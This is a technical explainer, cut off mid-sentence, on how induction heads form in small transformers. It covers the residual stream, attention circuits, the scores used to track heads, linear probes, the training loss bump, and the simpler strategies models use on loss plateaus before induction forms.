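# How representations change when induction heads form in small transformers

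## The induction circuit and the vectors it works on

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the neural network behind almost all current language models. When a token repeats, the head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found these heads in models with only two layers, named them, and worked out from the weights how they operate. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then showed that the heads form abruptly during a short period early in training, called the phase change, when the model's use of context also improves sharply.

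A network stores information as directions in vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Researchers know roughly when the induction circuit forms and what it consists of, so it is a good case for testing whether old directions keep their meaning when a network acquires a new mechanism, and whether a measuring tool fitted to the network beforehand still gives correct readings afterwards.

### The residual stream

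A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some 50,000 entries. At every position it outputs a probability for each token that could come next. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The model's weights are adjusted to lower the average loss, and researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

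Between input and output, the model keeps one vector per token position, and this vector is the residual stream. It starts as the embedding of the token, and every layer adds something to it:

$$x_i^{(0)} = W_E t_i, \qquad x_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l-1)} + \sum_h h(x^{(l-1)})_i, \qquad \text{logits}_i = W_U x_i^{(L)}$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, and the sum runs over the attention heads $h$ in layer $l$. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, or readout, turns the last vector into one score (a logit) per vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Full-size transformers also have a feed-forward network (MLP) in each layer, which adds its own term. Much of the work on induction heads leaves out the MLPs because attention-only models are far easier to analyze.

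The residual stream is a running sum, so a vector that one layer adds stays there until a later layer adds its negative. Different components can also avoid interfering with each other by using different subspaces, because the stream has hundreds of dimensions even in small models, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128.

The coordinates of the residual stream have no meaning of their own. If we replace every vector $x$ in the stream by $Rx$, for any rotation $R$, and rotate all the matrices that write to the stream or read from it to match, the model's outputs don't change. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the residual stream has no privileged basis (they set aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates the picture a little). After such a rotation, a measuring tool fitted to the old coordinates would give meaningless results, even though the model behaves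 identically. Training may not rotate the stream this way, but any comparison of two checkpoints has to allow for the possibility.

### Two circuits in every head

Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between positions. A head computes three vectors from each residual vector: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at an earlier position $j$ determines how much of the value at $j$ the head moves to $i$.

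Elhage and colleagues regrouped the matrices so that the two halves of this operation come apart. With the usual scaling by the head's dimension $d_h$, the attention from $i$ to $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \quad j \le i, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

and the vector that the head adds at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

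where $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream. The query-key circuit $W_{QK}$ decides where the head attends. The output-value circuit $W_{OV}$ decides what it writes once it attends there. The softmax makes the weights $A_{ij}$ positive and makes them add up to 1 for each $i$.

The split matters because, layer normalisation aside, the only nonlinearity in an attention-only model is in how it chooses where to attend. If we record all the attention patterns on one run and hold them fixed on a second, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens.

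### "Mrs Dursley ... Mrs"

The standard example is the first page of *Harry Potter*, which opens with "Mr and Mrs Dursley" and repeats "Mrs" some sentences later. The small model trained in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a tokeniser that splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". The correct token after the second "Mrs" is therefore "D", which the induction circuit predicts using two heads in different layers.

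The previous-token head sits in the earlier layer and has done its part long before the second "Mrs" arrives. At the position of the first "D", it attends one step back, to "Mrs". It makes this choice on position alone, whatever the tokens are. Its output-value circuit then adds a transformed copy of the embedding of "Mrs" to the vector at "D". Writing $e$ for embeddings and leaving out the other heads, that vector is now

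$$x_{\text{D}} = e_{\text{D}} + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{\text{Mrs}}$$

The vector at "D" encodes both that token and the one before it, "Mrs". The vector at every other position in the text likewise encodes its own token and the previous one.

The induction head, in the later layer, acts at the second "Mrs". Its query comes from the embedding of the current token. Its keys come mostly from the part of each earlier vector that the previous-token head wrote. The attention score toward the first "D" therefore contains the term

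$$e_{\text{Mrs}}^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{\text{Mrs}}$$

which compares "Mrs" with "Mrs". If the product of the two matrices favours pairs of identical tokens, the score is high exactly where the preceding token equals the current one. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because one head's output feeds another head's keys. The token "D" itself hardly matters for the score.

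The induction head attends to "D" and passes the vector there through its output-value circuit, which copies the token by raising the logit of "D". Once "D" is the current token, the head attends to the first "urs" and raises its logit, which continues the surname. If the current token has not appeared earlier in the text, the head attends to the first token and adds almost nothing.

The circuit works just as well on random tokens, since it only requires the matrices to treat a token as similar to itself. Neither head stores the fact that "Dursley" follows "Mrs". When the passage first reaches "Mrs Potter", the circuit raises the probability of "D" after "Mrs", and Olsson and colleagues found that models get worse at predicting the actual next token there when induction heads form.

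Trained previous-token heads follow this scheme fairly closely, but induction heads follow it less closely. In a replication note printed with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention patterns in a two-layer model with idealised ones and measured how much of each head's contribution to the loss survived. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending to exact matches (and otherwise to the first token) recovered about 65%. Allowing for matches on two consecutive tokens recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

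An induction head can also be built in a second way, which *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares with the first. A duplicate-token head at the second "Mrs" attends to the first "Mrs" and copies its *position* into the current vector. The induction head then uses that position in its query to attend to the token that follows the first "Mrs". Olsson and colleagues saw signs of this design in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that adds position information to the residual stream. Their own models keep position information out of the stream, so those models could not use this design. The new information to look for when comparing representations therefore depends on the design, and is either the identity of the previous token or the position where the current token last occurred.

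### Why one layer is not enough

To attend to "D" because "Mrs" came before it, a head needs a key at "D" that depends on "Mrs". The vector entering the first layer at "D" encodes only that token and perhaps its position. A head in an earlier layer therefore has to copy information about "Mrs" to the position of "D", which is impossible in a one-layer model.

Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer attention-only model can instead learn a table of word-pair statistics and many "skip-trigrams", which are rules of the form "if token A occurred somewhere earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". Many of these do a crude form of copying, in which a head attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and makes them more likely. Because separate tables determine where a head attends and what it writes, a head that promotes both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at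 bay" must also promote the mistaken "keep ... in bay".

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a lower bound on the size of any one-layer transformer that solves the task, whatever method it uses. If the model has $h$ heads, width $m$ and $p$ bits of numerical precision, and solves the task on sequences of length $n$, then $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer transformer needs only a constant number of heads, constant width, and precision that grows like $\log n$.

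The proof uses a communication problem. Alice holds $k$ secret bits, and Bob has to learn bit number $i^*$. Alice does not know $i^*$ and can send only one message, so the message needs at least $k$ bits. The two of them build the transformer's input together. Alice's bits fill every second place, and Bob fills the gaps with zeros, except for a question mark just before bit $i^*$ and another at the end of the sequence. The correct induction output at the final question mark is the bit that followed the earlier one, which is bit $i^*$. An attention head outputs a weighted average, and Alice can summarise her share of that average in one vector and one normalising number, which take roughly $mp$ bits per head. If the transformer always gets the answer right, Bob can recover his bit from these summaries, so they must total at least $k$ bits.

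The theorem rules out a one-layer solution whose size stays fixed as the text gets longer, but it does not by itself rule out one at the sizes people actually train. A layer with 8 heads, width 256 and 16-bit numbers has $hmp = 32{,}768$, far above a context of 1,024 tokens.

For small models, the more persuasive evidence comes from training them. Olsson and colleagues never saw induction heads form in an ordinary one-layer model. They then changed the architecture so that each key became a learned blend of the current position's key and the previous one's,

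$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

with $\sigma(\alpha)$ a trainable number between 0 and 1. With this one modification, one-layer models did acquire the improved use of context, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. A key that carries information about the preceding token was the missing ingredient.

### Three scores

To follow the circuit through training, researchers score every head at every checkpoint. Details vary between papers, and the variations are not always harmless.

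The *previous-token score* is the average attention that a head pays to the position immediately before the current one. On a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{PT}(h) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A^h_{i,\,i-1}$$

It runs from 0 to 1. Olsson and colleagues computed it on text from the training distribution and averaged it over ten examples. Hoogland and colleagues used 10,000 random sequences of 16 to 64 tokens and measured it only at the last token of each.

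The *prefix-matching score* does the same for the induction pattern. Take a block of $P$ random tokens, all different, and repeat it once. Each token in the second copy then has exactly one earlier occurrence, $P$ places back, and the position to attend to is the one just after that:

$$\text{PM}(h) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=P+1}^{2P} A^h_{i,\,i-P+1}$$

Olsson and colleagues used sequences with a start-of-sequence token followed by four copies of a block of 25 random tokens. The tokens must be random because a head that attends to plausible next words could score well on ordinary text without doing induction.

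The "+1" in the subscript is easy to get wrong. Olsson and colleagues corrected their wording of the definition after publication, and the appendix of Hoogland and colleagues describes attention from the second A back to the first A. Taken literally, that description would give high scores to duplicate-token heads and low scores to induction heads. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, unambiguously define the attended position as the position of the earlier copy plus one.

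A high prefix-matching score shows only that a head attends to the right place. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to copy, meaning that its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. They measure copying separately, by passing the head's output straight through the readout and checking which logits go up.

The *in-context learning score* ignores heads altogether and looks at the model's predictions. It is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts:

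$$\text{ICL} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_{500} - \ell_{50}\right]$$

A model that benefits from the extra context has a lower loss late in the text, so a more negative score is better. (Olsson and colleagues flip the sign in some plots, so that higher is better.) Their models with two or more layers end up with an improvement of about 0.4 nats, which means the geometric mean of the correct token's probability is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

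Because the score is a difference, it can change even when induction does not. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that deleting most heads other than induction heads made in-context learning look better. The damaged model had become worse at ordinary prediction, so repetition in the context could improve its predictions more. The score is therefore useful for marking when behaviour changes, but much less useful for measuring how much induction a model does.

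### Probes, and two ways for them to survive

None of the three scores shows what the residual vectors encode. For that, the usual tool is a linear probe, a linear classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors while leaving the model itself alone. One runs a checkpoint over many texts, collects the residual vector $x$ at a chosen layer for each position, and labels each vector with the property of interest, say whether the previous token was "Mrs". Then one fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

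$$\hat p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

predicts the label, where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tests the result on texts that played no part in the fitting. The unit vector $w/\lVert w\rVert$ is the direction along which the probe reads the property.

Chance can be too low a baseline for a previous-token probe on natural text. The probe can beat it before any previous-token head exists, because the current token gives hints about the one before it ("urs" usually follows "D"). Random sequences contain no such hints, so a probe that beats chance on them shows that some head has moved the information.

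To compare directions from two checkpoints, one takes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Random directions tend to be closer to perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces than in two or three dimensions. In 256 dimensions, their cosine is typically within about 0.06 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3, or an angle of 73 degrees, is far more overlap than chance would give.

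A low cosine might mean that one property has moved within the stream, or that the whole stream has turned. Procrustes alignment separates these cases. Run both checkpoints on the same tokens and stack the residual vectors as the rows of two matrices, $X$ (earlier) and $Y$ (later), usually after subtracting the mean from each. The task is to find the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings them closest:

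$$\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert XR - Y\rVert_F, \qquad R = UV^\top \ \text{ where } \ X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The second formula gives $R$ directly from a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation. If $XR$ matches $Y$ almost perfectly, the two checkpoints hold the same arrangement of vectors in different coordinates. Any remaining mismatch is change that no rotation can explain. But a rotation in 256 dimensions has 32,640 free parameters, so the fit is reliable only if it also holds on tokens not included in $X$ or $Y$.

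Whether a probe survives the phase change can mean two things. The first is whether the information is still linearly decodable, which can be tested with a refitted probe, by training a new probe at each checkpoint and seeing whether accuracy holds up. The second is whether the information still lies along the same direction, which requires a frozen probe, fitted at one checkpoint and applied unchanged at another.

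A probe refitted at each checkpoint and a probe frozen at the first can give completely different results. Suppose a property lies along the first axis of a two-dimensional stream at one checkpoint and along the second axis at the next, with the first axis now carrying something unrelated. The refitted probe scores 100% at both checkpoints, while the frozen probe drops to chance at the second. Apart from noise in the fitting, the frozen probe cannot outperform the refitted one, because refitting could always return the old weights. The gap between them is the accuracy lost by not retraining. If the gap closes after Procrustes alignment maps the later vectors back into the earlier coordinates, a rotation of the stream caused it.

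Neither kind of probe shows whether the model uses the information. A previous-token head can write to the residual stream that the preceding token was "Mrs" at a checkpoint where no later head reads it, and both probes would still detect it.

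## The loss bump and what happens during it

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, first noticed the loss bump in the training curve of a two-layer model. Olsson and colleagues then looked for it in 34 transformers, each trained once, and found it in all except the ordinary one-layer models.

Twenty-four of the 34 models are small, with one to six layers. Half of these small models have no MLPs, and the 24 cover two training datasets. Six others are full-scale models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and the last four belong to an experiment on the architecture. The team saved 200 checkpoints for each small model over about 10 billion tokens of training, one every 50 million tokens, but had only 14 or 15 for each full-scale model. At the small models' checkpoints, they also made more than 50,000 deletions of individual attention heads, measuring the effect of each.

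### A steeper stretch of the loss curve

Despite the bump's name, the loss keeps falling during it. A typical training curve falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. At the bump, the curve steepens again for a while before it flattens out, which Olsson and colleagues saw nowhere else in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the bump as a small peak, which is how it looks on a plot of how fast the loss is falling. A small multi-layer model has about the same loss as a one-layer model until the bump, and a lower loss from then on.

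The steep stretch coincides with the jump in in-context learning. Before it, the loss at the 500th token is less than 0.15 nats below the loss at the 50th. Afterwards the difference is about 0.4 nats and stays there for the rest of training. Other choices of token positions give similar results. Before the jump, predictions mostly stop improving around the 50th token of a text, and afterwards they keep improving well past it. Olsson and colleagues place the jump at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, although it comes earlier in the small models, at about 1 to 3 billion. The prefix-matching scores of some heads rise sharply in the same period.

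Oddly, models of every size from two layers to 13 billion parameters reach about the same score, 0.4 nats. Larger models predict better, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. The mechanism behind a constant score may still change during training. As the loss at the 50th token falls, reducing it by a further 0.4 nats later in the text probably gets harder, and mechanisms that form later in training may supply part of that reduction.

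### Better on some tokens, worse on others

Olsson and colleagues compared the model's predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* at the start and end of the window. Most of the changes are on repeated tokens. "The Dursleys" occurs several times, and the loss on its last token, "leys", drops sharply because the model can now copy it from an earlier occurrence. But the loss rises at the first "Mrs Potter" because the model now predicts "D", the start of "Dursley", after "Mrs".

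The training curve shows only the average of all such changes, which can be very small. Take 1,000 tokens, and suppose that at 100 of these positions the induction circuit finds something to copy (the numbers are invented). The old model gave the correct token a probability of 0.2 at each of the 100. The new model puts half its weight on the copied token and half on its old prediction. Where copying is right, the probability rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the loss falls by ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Where copying is wrong, the probability halves to 0.1, and the loss rises by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If copying is right 45 times and wrong 55 times, the average loss changes by

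$$\frac{-45\ln 3 + 55\ln 2}{1000} \approx -0.011 \text{ nats}$$

A hundred predictions have changed by 0.88 nats on average, but the average loss has changed by only about 0.01 nats. Putting less weight on copying makes little difference. The best weight in this example, about 0.31, lowers the average loss by only 0.016 nats. In the real models, the gains must have outweighed the losses by more than this, or the bump would have been very hard to see.

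Olsson and colleagues avoided the cancellation by tracking each token's loss separately. They picked one token from each of 10,000 texts and recorded the losses on those tokens at every checkpoint. Each checkpoint is then a point in 10,000-dimensional space, where an improvement on one token can't cancel a worsening on another. In the 1,000-token example above, the model's point moves by 9.0 nats. If every token's loss had fallen by 0.011 nats instead, the point would have moved by only 0.36 nats.

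They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a cloud of points varies most, and kept the first two. On the resulting map, each training run traces a path. The paths of models with more than one layer turn abruptly during the window, but the one-layer model's path does not. The map plots predictions rather than the residual stream, so the turn is good evidence that the model starts to behave differently, but it doesn't show which internal directions changed.

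### Testing the cause

All of the evidence so far is about timing, and two things that happen together may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that during this window the model may acquire a general ability to use one layer's output in another, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible.

The training schedule is another possible cause of the bump. In the small models, the learning rate increased gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens (a practice called warmup), which overlaps with their window of 1 to 3 billion tokens. But warmup alone can't explain the bump, because the ordinary one-layer models had the same warmup and showed no bump.

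The evidence suggests that an unusual batch of text did not set off the phase change. Such a batch was a possible cause because all models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order. But the small models trained on the second dataset, which contained only internet books, also went through the phase change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training samples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over training, although the induction scores jumped in a short window. Masking 95% of the samples in that window did not stop the heads from forming.

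One-layer models can't easily form induction heads, so their lack of a loss bump fits the idea that induction heads cause it. But one-layer models also differ from deeper ones in many other ways. The experiment with blended keys, which Olsson and colleagues call "smeared keys", changes much less. With blended keys, the phase change appears in a one-layer model and comes earlier in a two-layer one. The improvement moved together with the induction heads. If they were only one of several major causes, one would expect only part of the improvement to come early.

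Barez and colleagues point out that deleting a head from a finished model can't give this kind of evidence, because it shows that the model needs the head now. The smeared-key experiment intervenes on how the circuit forms. Still, blended keys should help any mechanism that uses information about the previous token, and induction is only one of these. Olsson and colleagues ran the experiment on one- and two-layer models and conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the improvement. Larger models may also use other mechanisms.

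Olsson and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from deleting heads. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appears to come from the induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. They also computed how each of the 10,000 token losses changed between the start and the end of the window. Deleting an induction head shifts the losses in roughly the opposite direction, as if it partly undid the phase change. In the six-layer attention-only model, deleting one head that forms in the second half of training has the same effect, although it is not an induction head. Olsson and colleagues list this among their unexplained findings.

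Their method of deleting heads can understate the importance of previous-token heads, the other half of the circuit. They first ran the intact model and recorded where every head attended. Then they ran it again without the chosen head, holding all the attention patterns at their recorded values. After a previous-token head is deleted, the induction head still attends to the right place, because its pattern was recorded while the previous-token head was still working.

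Deletions are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Removing a head can shift the input to an MLP and disrupt its neurons, even if the head did nothing useful. If two heads do the same job, removing one may make little difference. In the six-layer model with MLPs, deleting one of the induction heads even has the opposite effect on the in-context learning score. The full-scale models have no deletion experiments, partly because the compute required grows faster than model size.

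Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Full-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and improvement appear together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Architecture changes (one layer, smeared keys) | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Deleting heads | Strong | Medium | No experiment |

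The "medium" rating for the timing evidence in full-scale models seems generous, given how few checkpoints those models had. "In-context learning" here means only that the loss is lower later in a text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, cite Yin and Steinhardt, who found that a different set of heads is responsible when a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement in small attention-only models is strong, but it does not settle how large models learn tasks from examples.

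### When the bump is visible

To see the bump, one has to look at the right time, which depends on how much text the model processes at each step. Aoyama and colleagues trained mostly two-layer models, with batches of 4 to 512 sequences and contexts of 4 to 2,048 tokens. They found that the number of training tokens $N$ at which induction heads start to form is approximately

$$N \approx e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

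where $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence. With a context of 1,024 tokens, a batch size of 16 gives about 46 million tokens and a batch size of 512 gives about 410 million. The number of parameters made no significant difference, and the formula also fitted existing models of up to 7 billion parameters.

The formula fits the small models of Olsson and colleagues less well. These models had a context of 8,192 tokens and processed about a million tokens per step. The formula gives roughly 0.4 billion tokens for this setup, but the observed window starts at about 1 billion. The context is longer than any that Aoyama and colleagues used, and the slow warmup may also have delayed the change.

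Context length and repetition in the text also affect how sharp the change is. With shorter contexts, prefix-matching scores rose more gradually, and with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads did not form. Reducing the share of text samples with repeated word pairs made the rise more gradual without clearly changing when it began. The 16-token limit probably depends on the data. In a comment printed with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum reports that models easily learned induction on a synthetic dataset with a context of only 4 tokens.

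Researchers who rely on published checkpoints may miss the window completely. The first public checkpoint of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, comes after 20 billion tokens, and Xu (2026) found in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* that it already contains induction heads. Pythia 1B is much more useful here because its first trained checkpoint comes after only 2 million tokens. Even Olsson and colleagues had few checkpoints for their full-scale models, because they saved each one at twice the step count of the last. For most of these models, that gives checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. Only one is inside the window of 2.5 to 5 billion, which isn't enough to show whether a change was sudden. The loss curve is less of a problem if the training log is available, since the log usually records the loss far more often than the weights are saved.

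Even with frequent measurements, learning-rate warmup can make the bump hard to identify. The rising learning rate may itself make the loss fall faster, which could imitate a bump or mask a real one. A one-layer model trained on the same schedule is a useful control because it should show the effect of warmup without the induction circuit.

Averaging is the most general problem, but it hardly arises on a task where every answer requires copying. On such a task, the bump becomes a steep drop. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports an example in a small transformer. The loss plateaus at ln 2, the loss from guessing between two options, then drops almost to zero as the induction circuit forms. Accuracy rises from about 50% to 99.99%.

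In ordinary text, by contrast, sudden changes in many separate tokens can add up to a smooth curve. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens while they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The loss on a typical token stays nearly flat, drops within a limited stretch of training, and then stays nearly flat again. Yet the average loss follows a smooth power law after the initial stage. If $p(\tau)$ is the share of tokens whose drop is centred at time $\tau$, and $g$ is the typical shape of a drop's rate over time, then the average loss at time $a$ falls at a rate of about

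$$-\frac{dL}{da} \approx \int p(\tau)\, g(a-\tau)\, d\tau$$

The average loss therefore shows a bump only where unusually many drops happen close together. The induction circuit can cause a bump because it affects every kind of text that repeats itself. A mechanism that helps with rarer patterns could form just as suddenly without visibly changing the loss curve.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports a similar contrast in BERT models, which learn to fill in masked words. In the ordinary model, predictions based on short and long stretches of context all improve at once. When the researchers suppressed a type of attention that tracks grammar, the improvements came one after another, and the loss fell much more gradually. The researchers are cautious about whether the staggered timing explains the smoother curve.

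Even the loss on a single example can combine several changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a model to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by their loss curves, they recovered the digit positions but not the skill of carrying a one. They recovered carrying only when they also split each loss curve by the directions in which the weights had moved.

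A smooth loss curve is poor evidence against sudden changes inside a model. Barez and colleagues note that many heads can develop gradually and still produce a sharp change together, so a bump doesn't prove that any single head changed suddenly.

Researchers can also look for the transition without using the loss curve. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient at successive checkpoints of a two-layer attention-only model. The coefficient is lower when more small changes to the weights leave the loss unaffected. They divided training into five stages at the points where the coefficient briefly levelled off. The induction circuit formed during the third and fourth stages, after the model had learned common word pairs and longer phrases.

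## What the model does on the plateau before the drop

A model usually predicts better than chance both on the plateau of a synthetic copying task and before the loss bump in training on ordinary text. It does so using methods simpler than induction, and a probe trained at this stage is fitted to the vectors those methods produce.

### Single tokens before pairs

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer attention-only models on a task whose best solution is a form of induction. Each sequence has 100 tokens from a vocabulary of two or three, and comes from a Markov chain, a table that gives the probability of each next token after each current one. Every sequence has a new random table, so the model can't memorise it and has to estimate it from the context.

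A crude method is to count how often each token has occurred so far (the unigram strategy). The better method is to look at what followed earlier copies of the current token (the bigram strategy). If token $a$ has had $N_a$ successors so far, $c_{ab}$ of them were token $b$, and the vocabulary has $k$ tokens, the bigram estimate is

$$\hat P(b \mid a) = \frac{c_{ab} + 1}{N_a + k}$$

In the context A B A C A B A, four of the seven tokens are A, so a unigram counter makes A the most likely next token. But A has never followed A here, while B has followed it twice and C once. The smoothed bigram estimate is therefore 1/2 for B, 1/3 for C and 1/6 for A. A head that carries out this bigram strategy is an induction head that averages over all earlier copies of the current token.

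The loss falls quickly to the level of the unigram strategy, stays near it for a long time, then falls quickly again to near the best possible value. During the plateau, the model's predictions are closer to the unigram strategy than to the bigram one. At the second drop, they become closer to the bigram strategy. Ten runs with different random seeds all went through these stages, though the plateaus varied somewhat in length. One-layer models made no notable progress beyond the unigram level, even when trained eight times as long.

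The counts of these pairs differ from one sequence to the next, and a model that can use them already has the induction circuit. By contrast, the common word pairs that Hoogland and colleagues' model learned before its induction circuit formed are fixed facts about English, stored in the weights.

A head can carry out the unigram strategy by attending equally to everything. The vector at position $i$ is then

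$$x_i = e_i + W_{OV}\,\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} e_j$$

where $e_j$ is the embedding of the token at position $j$. The head has added a running tally of the tokens so far. The previous token is in the tally, but at position 50 it makes up only 2% of it, the same as any other. Uniform attention therefore gives a previous-token probe very little to work with.

Edelman and colleagues found that just before the second drop, the first layer begins to favour tokens an odd number of steps back, although only the token one step back belongs in the final solution. They link this to the eigenvalues of the random tables. In a chain that mostly alternates (A B A B), looking for places where the current token stood three steps earlier works as well as looking one step back, but looking two steps back gives the wrong answer. In a chain that mostly repeats tokens, looking two steps back gives the right answer.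 Averaged over many chains, the even distances roughly cancel out and the odd ones help a little. In a checkpoint from this short period, the first layer's output would blend the tokens one, three and five steps back, and a probe might identify that blend as the previous token.

### Why the simple solution lasts

The unigram strategy seems to delay learning of the better one. To test this, Edelman and colleagues trained some models only on chains in which every token is equally common in the long run, so that counting single tokens is useless. These models learned much faster, even when tested on the original mixture of chains. They trained other models on the same number of these sequences plus extra ones for which the unigram strategy is ideal. Those models took longer to learn, although they had more training data.

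Training may be slow on the plateau because the model's partial solution is a near-stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) cites work by Varre and colleagues that describes such solutions this way. Edelman and colleagues show something similar in a simplified model, where training doesn't push the first layer to attend to the previous token until the second layer has begun to match identical tokens.

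The number of partial solutions depends on the data. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that copying alone can't solve. The model sees four items with their labels, then has to predict the label of a fifth. Each sequence uses one of three possible ways of assigning labels to the 64 classes of item, and the model has to work out which one from the examples.

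With one head in each of its two attention layers, the model went through three circuits in turn:

| Circuit | What it uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-context | The fifth item only | 30–40% |
| Semi-context | The fifth item and the labels in the context | About 75% |
| Full-context | The item-label pairs as well | 100% |

The first circuit has memorised the possible labels for each item but can't choose between them, so it is right about a third of the time. The second is odder, because it uses the labels without checking which items they belong to. Minegishi and colleagues explain it with a simpler version that has two assignments and $K$ classes, each with its own label. The model has two candidate labels for the last item. If one of them appears earlier in the sequence, it belongs to another item, so the other candidate must be right. Their formula for how often this happens simplifies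 to $4/(K-1)$, and the accuracy is

$$\frac{4}{K-1} + \frac12\left(1 - \frac{4}{K-1}\right)$$

The formula gives an accuracy of 79% for 8 classes but only 56% for 32, and measured accuracies match it closely. In the full task, models with 128 or more classes did not form the semi-context circuit, which is consistent with the circuit becoming less useful as the number of classes grows.

The first layer starts attending from each label to the item just before it, as a previous-token head does, only in the third phase. Until then, the label positions carry little information about which item each label belongs to. When there is only one assignment and the answer is in the context, the task reduces to ordinary copying and accuracy rises in a single jump. There is thus no standard pre-induction representation shared by all models.

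### Nearly parallel vectors

The vectors on a plateau can also become very similar to one another. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, call this representation collapse. Their main task is a moving-window sum. The input is 16 random numbers $x_1, \dots, x_{16}$ between 1 and 16, followed by a separator, and the model has to continue with

$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_i = (x_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 17 \quad \text{for } i \ge 2$$

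Their model has one layer with one attention head and an MLP. Other researchers had blamed the softmax for sudden learning, so the model uses linear attention, which has no softmax, to exclude that cause. The model trains on 256 new sequences at every step, so it can't improve by memorising old ones.

During the plateau, the model gets $y_1$ right, since this only requires copying the first number. Most of its other outputs are wrong and repetitive. Within about 50 steps, about 80% of its outputs equal the next output, compared with about 6% in correct answers. Over the same period, the final hidden vectors at different output positions become nearly parallel, and their average cosine similarity, excluding the first output position, reaches about 0.95. These vectors are not nearly parallel in the untrained network.

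A cosine of 0.95 sounds as if almost nothing distinguishes the vectors, but there is more left than one might think. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part $m$ and an individual part $d_i$, all perpendicular to one another, with individual parts of equal length $\lVert d\rVert$. Then

$$\cos(x_i, x_j) = \frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2 + \lVert d\rVert^2}$$

and a cosine of 0.95 means that the individual part is about 23% as long as the shared part. A linear probe can subtract a constant vector through its offset, so collapse need not make a property unreadable. It does mean that the shared part dominates any comparison of raw vectors, which is a reason to subtract the mean first.

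The shared part seems to come from the attention head, which apparently adds almost the same large vector at every output position. Before the attention layer, the vectors keep roughly the same length and do not collapse. Just after it, they grow quickly and become nearly parallel.

### Intervening on attention

To see whether the head was improving during the plateau, Gopalani and Hu measured how much of its attention goes to the right places. If $\Omega$ is the set of position pairs that the finished solution uses, their measure is

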